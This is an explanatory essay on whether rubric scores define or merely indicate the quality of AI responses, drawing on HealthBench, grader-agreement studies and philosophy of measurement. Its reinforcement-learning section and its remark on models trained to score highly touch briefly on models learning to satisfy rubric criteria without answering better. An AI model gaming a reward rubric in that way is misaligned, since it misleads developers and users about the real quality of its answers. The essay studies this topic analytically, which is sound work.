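# Whether Meeting a Rubric's Criteria Defines the Quality of an AI Response or Only Correlates With It

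## How a rubric turns a response into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark students' work, and AI researchers use them to score language models' responses to questions with no single right answer, such as requests for a summary, medical advice or a research report. Each criterion names one property to look for, such as "tells the patient when to go to hospital". A grader, either a person or another language model, decides whether the response has each property. A formula then combines those decisions into one number, the rubric score.

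People commonly read a rubric score as a measure of how good the response is, but they disagree about what justifies reading it that way. Some hold that being a good response to a given request just means meeting the right criteria. Others hold that meeting the criteria is evidence of quality, or that it counts towards a judgment of quality without settling it.

### Who writes the criteria and who checks them

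*Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* describes how teachers at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain mark the medical records that students write after interviewing simulated patients. They use a checklist, which is a rubric made up entirely of yes-or-no items. The staff drew its 48 items from clinical guidelines, Spanish legal requirements for medical records and the school's own curriculum. Twenty-one items concern the history of the present illness, three the assessment and plan, and one the order and clarity of the writing. By choosing these items, the staff decided, before marking any record, that a thorough history matters much more than clear writing.

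Rubric items can also be ordered scales (how helpful, from low to high) or unordered categories, as in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which score each criterion separately, from "holistic" ones, which give a single overall mark. Arguments about AI scoring mostly concern analytic rubrics.

Specialists in the subject of the question often write the rubric. Experienced AI researchers, for instance, wrote 931 criteria for the 65 questions of ResearcherBench, a test of systems that search and synthesise research literature. They weighted each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method), reports that each case and its rubric took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write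 and another 2 to 4 to review, and that the total cost was around 1.6 million yuan. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) identifies this expense as the main obstacle to using rubrics on a large scale.

Language models now do some of the work of writing rubrics. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of physicians' criteria to Japanese medicine by having a model draft the changes and specialists review them. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several methods in which a model writes a new rubric for every prompt without a specialist.

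Models do most of the grading too, since a large benchmark needs far more verdicts than experts could supply. The grading model typically receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a brief reason. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate request for each criterion so that one verdict doesn't influence the next.

### The formula, worked on a lease

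Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The rubric's author thinks the notice period matters most, because a tenant who gets it wrong may pay rent on an empty flat. Stating it correctly earns 5 points, and each of five minor facts earns 1 point. Inventing a term that isn't in the lease loses 5 points. Response A gives only the notice period, while Response B gives all five minor facts but not the notice period.

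| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct notice period | 5 | met | not met |
| States the day the rent falls due | 1 | not met | met |
| States the size of the deposit | 1 | not met | met |
| States who pays for water | 1 | not met | met |
| States whether the tenant may keep pets | 1 | not met | met |
| States where the tenant may park | 1 | not met | met |
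| Invents a term | −5 | not met | not met |
| Score | out of 10 | 5 | 5 |

On the last criterion "met" is bad news, which is a regular source of confusion in reading these tables. The usual formula adds the points for every criterion met, penalties included, and divides by the most a response could earn:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points on criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The denominator counts only positive points, so penalties never change the maximum. Both responses score 5/10, or 0.5. So does a complete summary that also invents a term, since 10 minus 5 is 5. A response that invents a term and earns no points scores −0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any negative score to zero, while other systems keep it, which lowers the average.

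Few tenants would find A and B equally useful. Most would presumably want A, though someone who already knew the notice period would get more from B. Ties like this are an ordinary result of adding points. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, different patterns of met criteria can have the same total. This tie also depends on the weights the rubric's author chose. If the notice period were worth 6 points, A would win by 6/11 to 5/11, and if all six wanted facts had equal weight, B would win by five to one. A weighted sum is also only one of several ways to combine criteria, and some of the others would give no credit to a summary without the notice period.

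### HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and it has become the standard example of rubric scoring. Hisada and colleagues describe rapid growth in medical rubric benchmarks since its release, in Chinese and Japanese as well as English. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message for the tested model to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, and a filter kept those that were relevant, realistic and consistent. Then 262 physicians, who between them had worked in 60 countries and 26 specialties, wrote a rubric for each conversation, producing 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

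Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero, and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the calculation. The lease formula gives each conversation a score, which may be negative. The benchmark score is the plain average of these scores, so a conversation with a long rubric counts no more than one with a short rubric. The average is then limited to the range from 0 to 1.

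The criteria include 34 "consensus" ones, which several physicians validated and which apply to many conversations. They cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to hospital in an emergency. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own queries. Its scoring procedure adjusts the rubric score for response length because length can influence automated evaluation, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

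To test GPT-4.1's grading, Arora and colleagues collected 60,896 physician judgments on the consensus criteria, covering 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and give the grader's macro-F1 as 0.709. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because physicians marked 77% of the items as met, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

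The grader scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against the others on the same items and obtained 0.672. Two or more physicians judged each item, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the items. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Arora and colleagues claimed that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. They called the remaining disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and attributed it to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and to differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication preferences.

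The reanalysis supports part of that explanation. The identity of the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in how harshly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement. The identity of the criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depends on the particular case. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a conversation left out context or was ambiguously phrased, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Even so, missing context explains only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

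Other checks found higher or lower agreement, depending on the items. In the Japanese adaptation, two physicians judging the same response against case-specific criteria agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect.) On 197 items in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reached a kappa of 0.897, a third settled their differences, and GPT-4.1 matched the result 95.9% of the time. A grader's agreement with experts looks high on items where the experts rarely disagree with each other. Scores also depend on which grader is used. When *MeditronFO* rescored an OpenAI model with a different grader, the model's score on the consensus criteria was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published, so the paper uses one grader for all its comparisons.

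### Reliability and validity

All of these figures concern reliability, which is how consistent scores are across repeated scoring or different graders. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of consistency in models that mark medical students' case summaries. It tested whether a model repeats its own score on a second run and whether that score matches the experts'. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For rubrics, that conclusion is usually that one response or model is better than another.

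A highly reliable score can still support the wrong conclusion. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tests prescribing advice for kidney disease. Its principal investigator designed the eligibility rules, wrote the test cases and the correct answers, and was the main rater, while a second rater applied the predefined labels. The article acknowledges that their agreement shows that two people can apply the rubric in the same way, but is not evidence that the rubric is right.

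Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with both machine-translated HealthBench criteria and criteria that doctors had adapted to Japan. One original criterion concerned a cough syrup. With only the drug's name changed to a Japanese one, it would have penalised an accurate statement about what the Japanese product contains, and a perfectly consistent grader would have applied that penalty every time. Across the criteria that the adaptation changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% that flipped from grading again, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. So a rubric can be wrong about a fair number of particular points and still put models in roughly the same order. Whether that makes it valid depends on whether the rubric is used to choose a model or to judge an answer.

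Researchers often treat a higher score as higher quality without comment. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), which uses HealthBench and two other benchmarks, states that "higher scores consistently indicate better quality". Shi and colleagues read a higher HealthBench score as better accuracy, instruction following and communication. The physicians' judgments described above cannot justify that reading, because those physicians were asked whether a response met a criterion, not whether it was good.

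### The score as a reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models by reinforcement learning. The model responds to a stock of prompts, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward across the prompts and the model's responses to them. A compiler can supply the reward for code, and an answer checker can supply it for mathematics. Where no such checker exists, developers have turned to rubrics, most often using a weighted sum as the reward, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a simpler reward, the fraction of criteria met, with all criteria weighted equally. Unlike a benchmark score, a reward changes the model, so the choice of formula affects which responses the model learns to give. If the lease rubric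 used equal weights, training would favour summaries like B.

### Defining criteria and indicators

Ludwig Wittgenstein drew the distinction needed in this dispute in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34 (the Wittgenstein Project publishes the text). He observed that when we are asked how we know something is so, we sometimes give a criterion and sometimes a symptom. Suppose medicine defines "angina" (here an illness of the throat, not of the heart) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a man's blood then meets the defining criterion for angina. His inflamed throat is a symptom, something that experience has taught us is associated with the bacillus. Saying that a man with the bacillus has angina only restates the definition, but saying that a man has angina whenever his throat is inflamed is a hypothesis, which the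 next patient might refute.

How often two things occur together does not determine whether one defines the other or only correlates with it. Wittgenstein imagines discovering that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people show the usual signs of toothache, such as holding the cheek. The patch may never mislead, but the only reason to treat it as a sign of toothache is that the two have always coincided. Someone asked why holding the cheek shows toothache would soon run out of reasons, because people learn the word "toothache" partly by having such behaviour pointed out to them.

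What a rubric calls a criterion may well be a symptom in Wittgenstein's sense. It is safer to speak of a defining criterion, whose satisfaction is part of what the quality word means, and an indicator, which goes with quality and is evidence of it, though either could occur without the other. Suppose two people are asked why stating the notice period makes a lease summary better. One replies that telling tenants what binds them is what a good lease summary does, which treats the notice period as a defining criterion. The other replies that summaries with the right notice period have generally turned out to be careful ones, which treats it as an indicator.

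The question is whether a response that meets a rubric's criteria is good by definition, or whether meeting them is only evidence of quality, which other facts could outweigh. The answer may differ between individual criteria and the total score. For example, someone could hold that stating the notice period is part of what "good" means for a lease summary, but deny that stating it is worth the same as including five minor facts.

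Wittgenstein thought that in most cases, a person asked which phenomenon is the defining criterion and which is a symptom could answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without deciding this, and he thought this need not be a fault. The phrase "good summary" may be similar. But people who write rubrics have to assign a number to each item, which forces them to make some decisions that ordinary speakers can leave unmade.

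Much of the argument about rubrics confuses three claims that need different evidence. One is that a good response must meet every criterion. A single good response that misses a criterion would refute this, and candidates are easy to find. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians score the answers. The average answer met 10.19 of 30 criteria. With a list that long, it seems more likely that a good response can miss some criteria than that most of those doctors answered badly. The result doesn't show whether a few of the criteria are indispensable.

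Another claim is that meeting every criterion and incurring no penalty is sufficient for a response to be good. Only a poor response with full marks can count against this claim.

The weakest claim is that scores correlate with quality, meaning that the higher-scoring responses in some collection tend to be better. A few exceptions do not refute a correlation. To establish one, someone must judge quality without using the rubric, and the result applies only to the collection examined. A correlation found among ordinary chatbots' answers might not hold among the answers of a model trained to score highly on the rubric.

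If the criteria define quality, then meeting them is necessary and sufficient for a good response. But they could be necessary and sufficient without defining quality, just as the red patch could accompany every toothache, appear at no other time, and still be a symptom. A correlation is compatible with either answer to the main question. Even if rubric scores closely tracked tenants' preferences over thousands of lease summaries, A and B would still be tied at 5.

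## The view that quality consists in meeting the criteria

Someone who takes the lease rubric to define a good summary can accept the tie between A and B. If a reader insists that A is better, they can ask in what respect. If the reader points to the consequences of missing the notice period, the rubric's author can give that item more points. If the reader can't name any respect, it is hard to see what "better" adds to "I prefer it". This reply has some force because other people can inspect, dispute and apply a written criterion, which they can't do with an unexplained verdict. The evaluator also doesn't have to suppose that quality is a hidden property behind the ones anyone can see.

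The plausible version of this view is that the right list of criteria defines quality. Hardly anyone would claim that just any written list does, so defenders of the view have to explain what makes a list right.

### Bridgman's operations

The boldest version of this view comes from physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he had to devise new measures as he went, which gave him reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, which became known as operationalism, length is what people find by laying a ruler along an object.

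Operationalism promised to prevent a kind of mistake that Einstein had exposed. Physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening at the same time without fixing a procedure for judging whether they did. Einstein supplied one, using light signals sent to the midpoint between the events. Bridgman thought that if physicists had asked for the procedure from the start, they would never have needed Einstein's revolution. An evaluator might hope for a similar benefit from a rubric, because it makes two teams write down how they would tell whose model is more helpful before they argue about it.

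Bridgman accepted that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with light strictly give two concepts, because they are different operations. He let scientists keep one name where the two methods agree, but only for convenience. By the same reasoning, two rubrics for one request would define two kinds of quality. The doctors who rewrote HealthBench's cough-syrup criterion for Japan would then have changed what was being measured rather than corrected an error.

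Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would split length and temperature into endless separate concepts, when science aims to connect them. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is. The physicist Henry Margenau asked what counts as an operation. If mental and pencil-and-paper operations count, the doctrine requires almost nothing, and if only laboratory procedures count, it requires too much. A criterion such as "shows empathy" raises Margenau's problem, because the only operation behind it is a grader's judgment.

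By the middle of the twentieth century most philosophers had turned against operationalism, and Bridgman had conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "going too far". Psychologists kept using operational definitions, but more modestly. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding without denying that hunger is a feeling, and a later generation treated such definitions as provisional. Many people probably use rubrics that way, as working definitions to revise when the results look wrong, but to do so they must have some idea of what a wrong result would be.

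### Conformance to requirements

Manufacturers arrived at a similar definition for practical reasons. Philip Crosby, who ran the quality system of the conglomerate ITT, defined quality as "conformance to requirements". According to UMass Lowell's *Philip B. Crosby*, a summary of one of his books, he contrasted this with defining quality as goodness. Managers had to set the requirements, and everyone had to know them, so that nobody judged quality by opinion. When Cabanis-Brewin (1997) interviewed him for *I'm the guru who was wrong*, Crosby gave the example of a cash machine. He asks for $200, he gets $200, and the withdrawal shows up in his account. Once those requirements are met, it would be odd to ask whether the withdrawal was also good.

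If quality means meeting the requirements, people argue about the requirements before the work begins. A worker can then tell whether a part is right without guessing at an inspector's taste. Rubrics offer AI developers the same advantage.

ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management, defines quality similarly. The 2015 edition, as the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces it in its entry *Quality*, defines it as the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". That could almost describe a rubric score, but the standard uses "requirement" broadly. In the 2005 wording, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sets out in *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005*, a requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and custom can imply one. A lease summary in dense legal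 Latin might contain all six facts on the rubric and still fail the unwritten requirement that the tenant can read it. So a person can accept the ISO definition and deny that quality consists only in meeting a written rubric.

The definition also does not specify whose requirements count. The consultancy Transition Support traces the wording from 1986 onwards and finds the question unresolved in successive editions. It adds that the earliest wording led people to believe that a product could be good enough if it satisfied its producer's needs.

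Joseph Juran, Crosby's rival, defined quality as "fitness for use". Quality Magazine's *Face of Quality* accepts both definitions in broad terms, but warns that quality comes in degrees, and that judging it only by whether a product falls within its specification misreads both men. The two definitions give different results when a product meets a bad specification. If the tenant wants to move out in March and the lease charges a large fee for leaving before June, a summary that includes all six facts but omits the fee conforms to the rubric and is unfit for this tenant's use. Crosby could answer that the requirements were wrong and should be fixed, but he would then be judging them by the tenant's use, as Juran would.

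Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what users need. A glossary from the software vendor Squoring shows the same split in two definitions of quality that it attributes to a single standard, IEEE 829: the degree to which a system meets specified requirements, and the degree to which it meets users' needs or expectations. A grader who goes through the lease rubric item by item is doing verification. Validation might mean giving the summaries to tenants and finding out whether they then gave notice on time. Anyone who thought quality was only conformance to the written rubric would have no reason to run that second test, which is Gillies's objection in engineering terms.

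### Items that make up what they measure

Social scientists have a statistical version of the dispute. They use the word "construct" for whatever a set of items is supposed to measure, and Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, contrasts two accounts of how items and construct are related. In reflective measurement the construct causes the answers. An employee who has a lot of autonomy will tend, because of it, to agree with statements like "making my own decisions". In formative measurement the items make up the construct. The stock example is socioeconomic status: people have high status because they are wealthy or well educated, and do not become wealthy or educated by having high status. In symbols,

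$$\text{reflective: } x_i = \lambda_i \xi + \delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{formative: } \eta = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\xi$ and $\eta$ are the constructs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the strengths of the links between items and constructs. In the reflective equation, $\delta_i$ is whatever else affects an item, including error. In the formative equation, $\zeta$ is the part of the construct that the items don't cover. Without $\zeta$, the construct is exactly a weighted sum of its items, which researchers call a composite or an index. The lease formula has this form, with each $\gamma_i$ equal to the criterion's points divided by the maximum.

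*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* notes that the correlations between formative items may be positive, negative or zero. For example, summaries that state the deposit may be no more likely than others to mention pets. That would cast doubt on at least one of the items if both were supposed to reveal one underlying trait, but it is not a defect if both facts are simply parts of a good summary.

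Dropping an item or changing its weight changes what the total measures, as Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*. Kruasom describes a slow version of this called construct drift. Researchers start with a broad set of items, delete those with weak statistical relationships to the rest, and report what remains under the original name. A benchmark team that pruned its criteria this way could end up with a very consistent score for a much narrower idea of a good answer.

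Edwards thinks researchers should abandon formative measurement. Several of his criticisms also apply to rubrics, though with different force. One is that a total of unlike things is ambiguous. Survey designers would reject a question that asked for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and dealings with colleagues, and Edwards argues that adding up three separate ratings creates the same ambiguity. Weights don't remove it, because an item's influence on the differences between totals also depends on how much the item varies. For a yes-or-no criterion worth $w$ points and met by a proportion $p$ of responses, the variance it contributes by itself is $w^2p(1-p)$. If 99% of summaries state the notice period, that 5-point criterion contributes 25 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.25. If half of them meet the 1-point criterion about pets, it also contributes 0.25, so it would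 affect the ranking about as much as the notice period does. A defender could fairly reply that this is how it should be, since summaries that nearly all get the main thing right can differ only in the details.

Edwards also objects that formative models treat recorded items as free of error, although people don't always report their income accurately. Rubrics have the same problem because graders can be wrong. When HealthBench's physicians disagreed about an item, some of them must have been wrong if the item had a right answer. Edwards suggests that actual income and actual education make up the construct, and that each recorded figure is fallible evidence of one of them. A careful defender of rubrics should likewise say that quality consists in the summary actually stating the notice period, and that the grader's tick is only evidence that it does.

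He also objects that researchers who estimate the weights in a formative model need an outcome that the construct affects, and that a different outcome can produce different weights and so a different construct. Rubric authors avoid this problem by choosing the weights themselves. They would face it if they fitted the weights to people's ratings, because tenants' ratings and landlords' ratings might well produce two meanings of "good summary".

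Edwards's most basic complaint is that a part cannot cause the whole it belongs to. If the items define the construct, he argues, then the two are the same thing, and the researcher has returned to Bridgman's operationalism. He allows that someone may define a construct as a combination of its items, but then it is "nothing more than a label for its dimensions considered collectively". A person who thinks quality consists in meeting the criteria can agree with nearly all of that, but they can't explain why a summary met the criteria by saying that it was good.

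Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) defended formative models in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, arguing that critics confuse items that cause a construct with items that merely compose it, and blame the former for problems that all indicators share. Their defence is little help to someone who wants to say that a rubric's list of criteria is complete, because it protects models in which the construct is distinct from the items and may have causes that the list omits. Guyon's *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) is more useful to that person. He reports that most authors had come to reject formative measurement, and he rejects it too, but he allows socioeconomic status as an index with no leftover term. A rubric score can be an index of that kind, but this does not settle whether it should be called "quality", because, as Kruasom observes, the rule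 for constructing a score does not establish what the score means.

### A rule for rubric writers

Some AI evaluators come close to claiming that quality consists in meeting the criteria. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 prompts with rubrics about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. They describe rubric scoring as breaking quality down into separate yes-or-no criteria, and they gave the writers six rules. Under the rule headed "Complete", a response that satisfies every positive criterion and triggers no negative one "must constitute a genuinely high-quality answer". Another rule requires the criteria to cover every aspect of a perfect response. The writers also had to put each fact in only one criterion, much as textbooks on formative measurement advise researchers to remove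 redundant items.

Abdoli and colleagues require that any answer with full marks be a good one, which is a much stronger condition than higher scores going with better quality.

Even so, they stop short of defining quality by the rubric. Rubric writers can fail to follow the instruction. If each rubric defined quality for its own prompt, every rubric would be complete however badly someone wrote it, and the instruction would be pointless. The word "genuinely" implies that a person could read a response with full marks, find it poor, and conclude that the rubric had a gap.

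The team built its rubrics in a way that makes such gaps less likely. An expert wrote the positive criteria from a model answer before any tested model had responded. An expert then read each response and added negative criteria to penalise every error in it. A response with an unforeseen fault would therefore lose points, provided the expert noticed. But the expert has to recognise the error from knowledge of the dialect and the culture, before any criterion covers it. When a grading model applies a fixed rubric to thousands of new responses, as in training, nobody adds the missing penalties.

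### Where the criteria settle the matter

The view is plainly correct for some requests, because someone entitled to set the requirement has set it. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, a response with three has done what the user asked, and there is nothing more to determine about the number. If a contract specifies oak doors, pine doors don't conform, even if they look nicer. If a company's written policy requires its support chatbot to give the complaints address whenever it refuses a refund, a refusal without the address doesn't comply with that policy.

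However, the criteria in these cases usually define "compliant", which is narrower than "good". Compliance is enough for quality only when nobody wants anything else from the response. A refusal can comply with the policy and still be rude, and a response can include the three bullet points its criteria require even if all three are false.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes tasks where quality may consist in meeting the criteria. This concession carries more weight because Sadler argues in most of the article that lists of criteria distort the grading of essays, designs and similar work. The exceptions are certain technical assignments, such as devising a method for solving a class of problems. Teachers can assess the method by whether it works, how much time and other overhead it uses, and how well it handles difficult cases,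 often by counting or running standard tests. Sadler writes that the criteria then "effectively exhaust the meaning of 'quality'", assuming that nothing else about the work has value.

A program might be correct, fast and robust, but so tangled that no colleague could maintain it. If anyone will have to maintain it, those three criteria no longer cover everything "quality" means. Sadler's exception also covers work that tests and measurements can largely assess, whereas AI developers use rubrics mostly where no automatic checker exists, so the definition fits best on the tasks where they least need a rubric.

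### What makes one rubric better than another

Most people would think the original lease rubric better than one that weighted all six facts equally. Someone who says that quality is whatever the rubric rewards has to explain what "better" could mean here.

One answer appeals to authority. Crosby thought managers should set requirements and that it was silly to leave this to customers, who don't always know what they want. He recalled that when American electronics companies asked people whether they would use a machine that sent copies of documents to someone else's desk, people said no, but a few years later everyone had a fax. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or other authority decides which criteria make up the construct, as in professional accreditation. Fiat works well for accreditation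 and for a user's choice of three bullet points, but approving a criterion can't determine what a cough syrup contains.

Agreement looks more promising. HealthBench's consensus criteria rest on it, and so do Sadler's technical criteria, which a discipline or industry already accepts. But if agreement makes a criterion right, then a profession that abandons an old criterion has changed its standard without learning anything, and doctors don't usually describe giving up a bad treatment that way. If agreement is only a sign that a criterion is right, then the experts are judging something they could all be wrong about.

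The remaining answer is Juran's, purpose, and it is probably the best of the three. The original rubric is better because a mistake about the notice period can be expensive, while a tenant who doesn't know where to park will ask. Purpose explains the weights as well as the items. It also means that the criteria are justified by how they help tenants, who differ in what they need.

A defender of this view can try writing the purpose into the rubric, with a criterion such as "tells this tenant what they need to know". A summary that met this criterion could hardly be bad. But to decide whether a summary meets it, the grader has to consider the whole text and the tenant's situation together, and the list of criteria was meant to replace that overall judgment.

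## The view that a rubric measures something that exists apart from it

If one lease rubric can be better than another, there must be something that a rubric can measure well or badly. Most people who design psychological and educational tests treat a score as evidence about something that would exist whether or not anyone gave the test, and they expect anyone who relies on the score to justify that inference. On this view, a score of 5 out of 10 shows only that a summary earned half the points on a list. Concluding that the summary is mediocre takes a further inference, which could be wrong even if the grader made no mistakes.

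### One cause behind the items

The simplest form of this view is reflective measurement, in which an underlying trait causes the item scores. In the diagram, an arrow means "causes":

```
                               ┌──> states the notice period
how carefully the chatbot  ────┼──> states the size of the deposit
read the lease                 └──> invents no term
```

Other things affect each item separately. The deposit may be on a page that scanned badly, or the grader may overlook a sentence.

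If the items have a common cause, they should correlate. A careful chatbot will usually get both the notice period and the deposit right, and a careless one will often get both wrong. Among equally careful readings, though, getting one right should reveal nothing about the other. Factor analysis is a statistical method for checking whether one unobserved variable could produce the correlations among the items. Internal consistency is a quicker check. In its standardised form, for $K$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, it is

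$$\frac{K\bar{r}}{1+(K-1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.098 give a consistency score of 0.52, and twenty such items give 0.68. A long rubric can therefore look fairly consistent even though its items are only weakly correlated.

The ten-item figures come from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu built short science answers from known ingredients and so knew which checklist items each one met. Internal consistency was 0.52 both for a language model's verdicts and for perfect verdicts. In simulations with the grader's error rate held fixed, it ranged from about 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in the share of items they met. A low value may therefore mean only that the answers were all of a similar standard. A high value doesn't show what the common cause is. The number of items an answer met correlated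 0.63 with its number of sentences, so an analyst who found a single factor would still have to work out whether it was knowledge or length.

These are the wrong checks for formative measurement, where the items make up the construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five indicators, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate. If a baby has a strong pulse but isn't breathing properly, that isn't evidence against the score, and dropping breathing to make the score more consistent would make it dangerous.

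### Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) presents a method for testers who have neither an outside standard they fully trust nor a body of content that everyone accepts as the definition of what they want to measure. It defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. When everyone does accept some body of content as the definition, a tester only has to sample it properly, which would be enough for the refund policy.

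Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That could equally mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern is what anxiety, rather than ambition, would produce. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a "nomological network". A test gains support when the network's predictions come true.

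Someone who thinks the lease rubric measures quality should be able to predict, for example, that tenants who read higher-scoring summaries will hold fewer false beliefs about their leases. Scores should fall if someone removes pages from the lease before the chatbot reads it, and should barely move if someone turns the summary's paragraphs into bullet points. If bullet points raised the scores a lot, the rubric or its grader would be rewarding layout. Correlations among the rubric's items count as support only if the theory of the trait predicts them, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity.

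They also thought a test could become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch, and a theory of molecular motion explained why. Alfred Binet's intelligence test won acceptance partly because it agreed with schoolteachers, but by 1955 psychologists would believe a child's IQ score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. A rubric could in principle start from experts' overall judgments and end up correcting them. But it is hard to name a theory of good summaries that could support a rubric as physics supported the thermometer.

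The method also depends on people sharing a theory. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works can convince the other that it doesn't. Similarly, if two developers disagree about whether a helpful medical answer should urge the user to see a doctor, the same evidence can lead them to opposite conclusions about whether a rubric measures helpfulness.

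### Messick's two threats

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick restated an account he had published in 1989. He named two main ways a score can misrepresent a construct, and he thought both were present in every assessment.

*Construct underrepresentation* occurs when an assessment leaves out something important. The lease rubric does this by omitting the fee for leaving early. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something unrelated to the construct raises or lowers the score. Hard reading passages in a science test, for instance, lower the marks of pupils who know the science but read poorly. A summary that includes "write to the landlord two months before you go" could lose the 5 points for the notice period because the grader is looking for the word "notice". Another could gain points for having a heading for every topic, even though the text under each one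 is vague.

Desai and colleagues found a likely case in BBQ, a benchmark that AI developers often report as a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

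Whether something is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, HealthBench awards points for communication quality, which are relevant if the score is taken to mean helpfulness but not if it is taken to mean medical accuracy. An evaluator therefore must define "quality" before looking for either threat, and two evaluators who define it differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same criterion.

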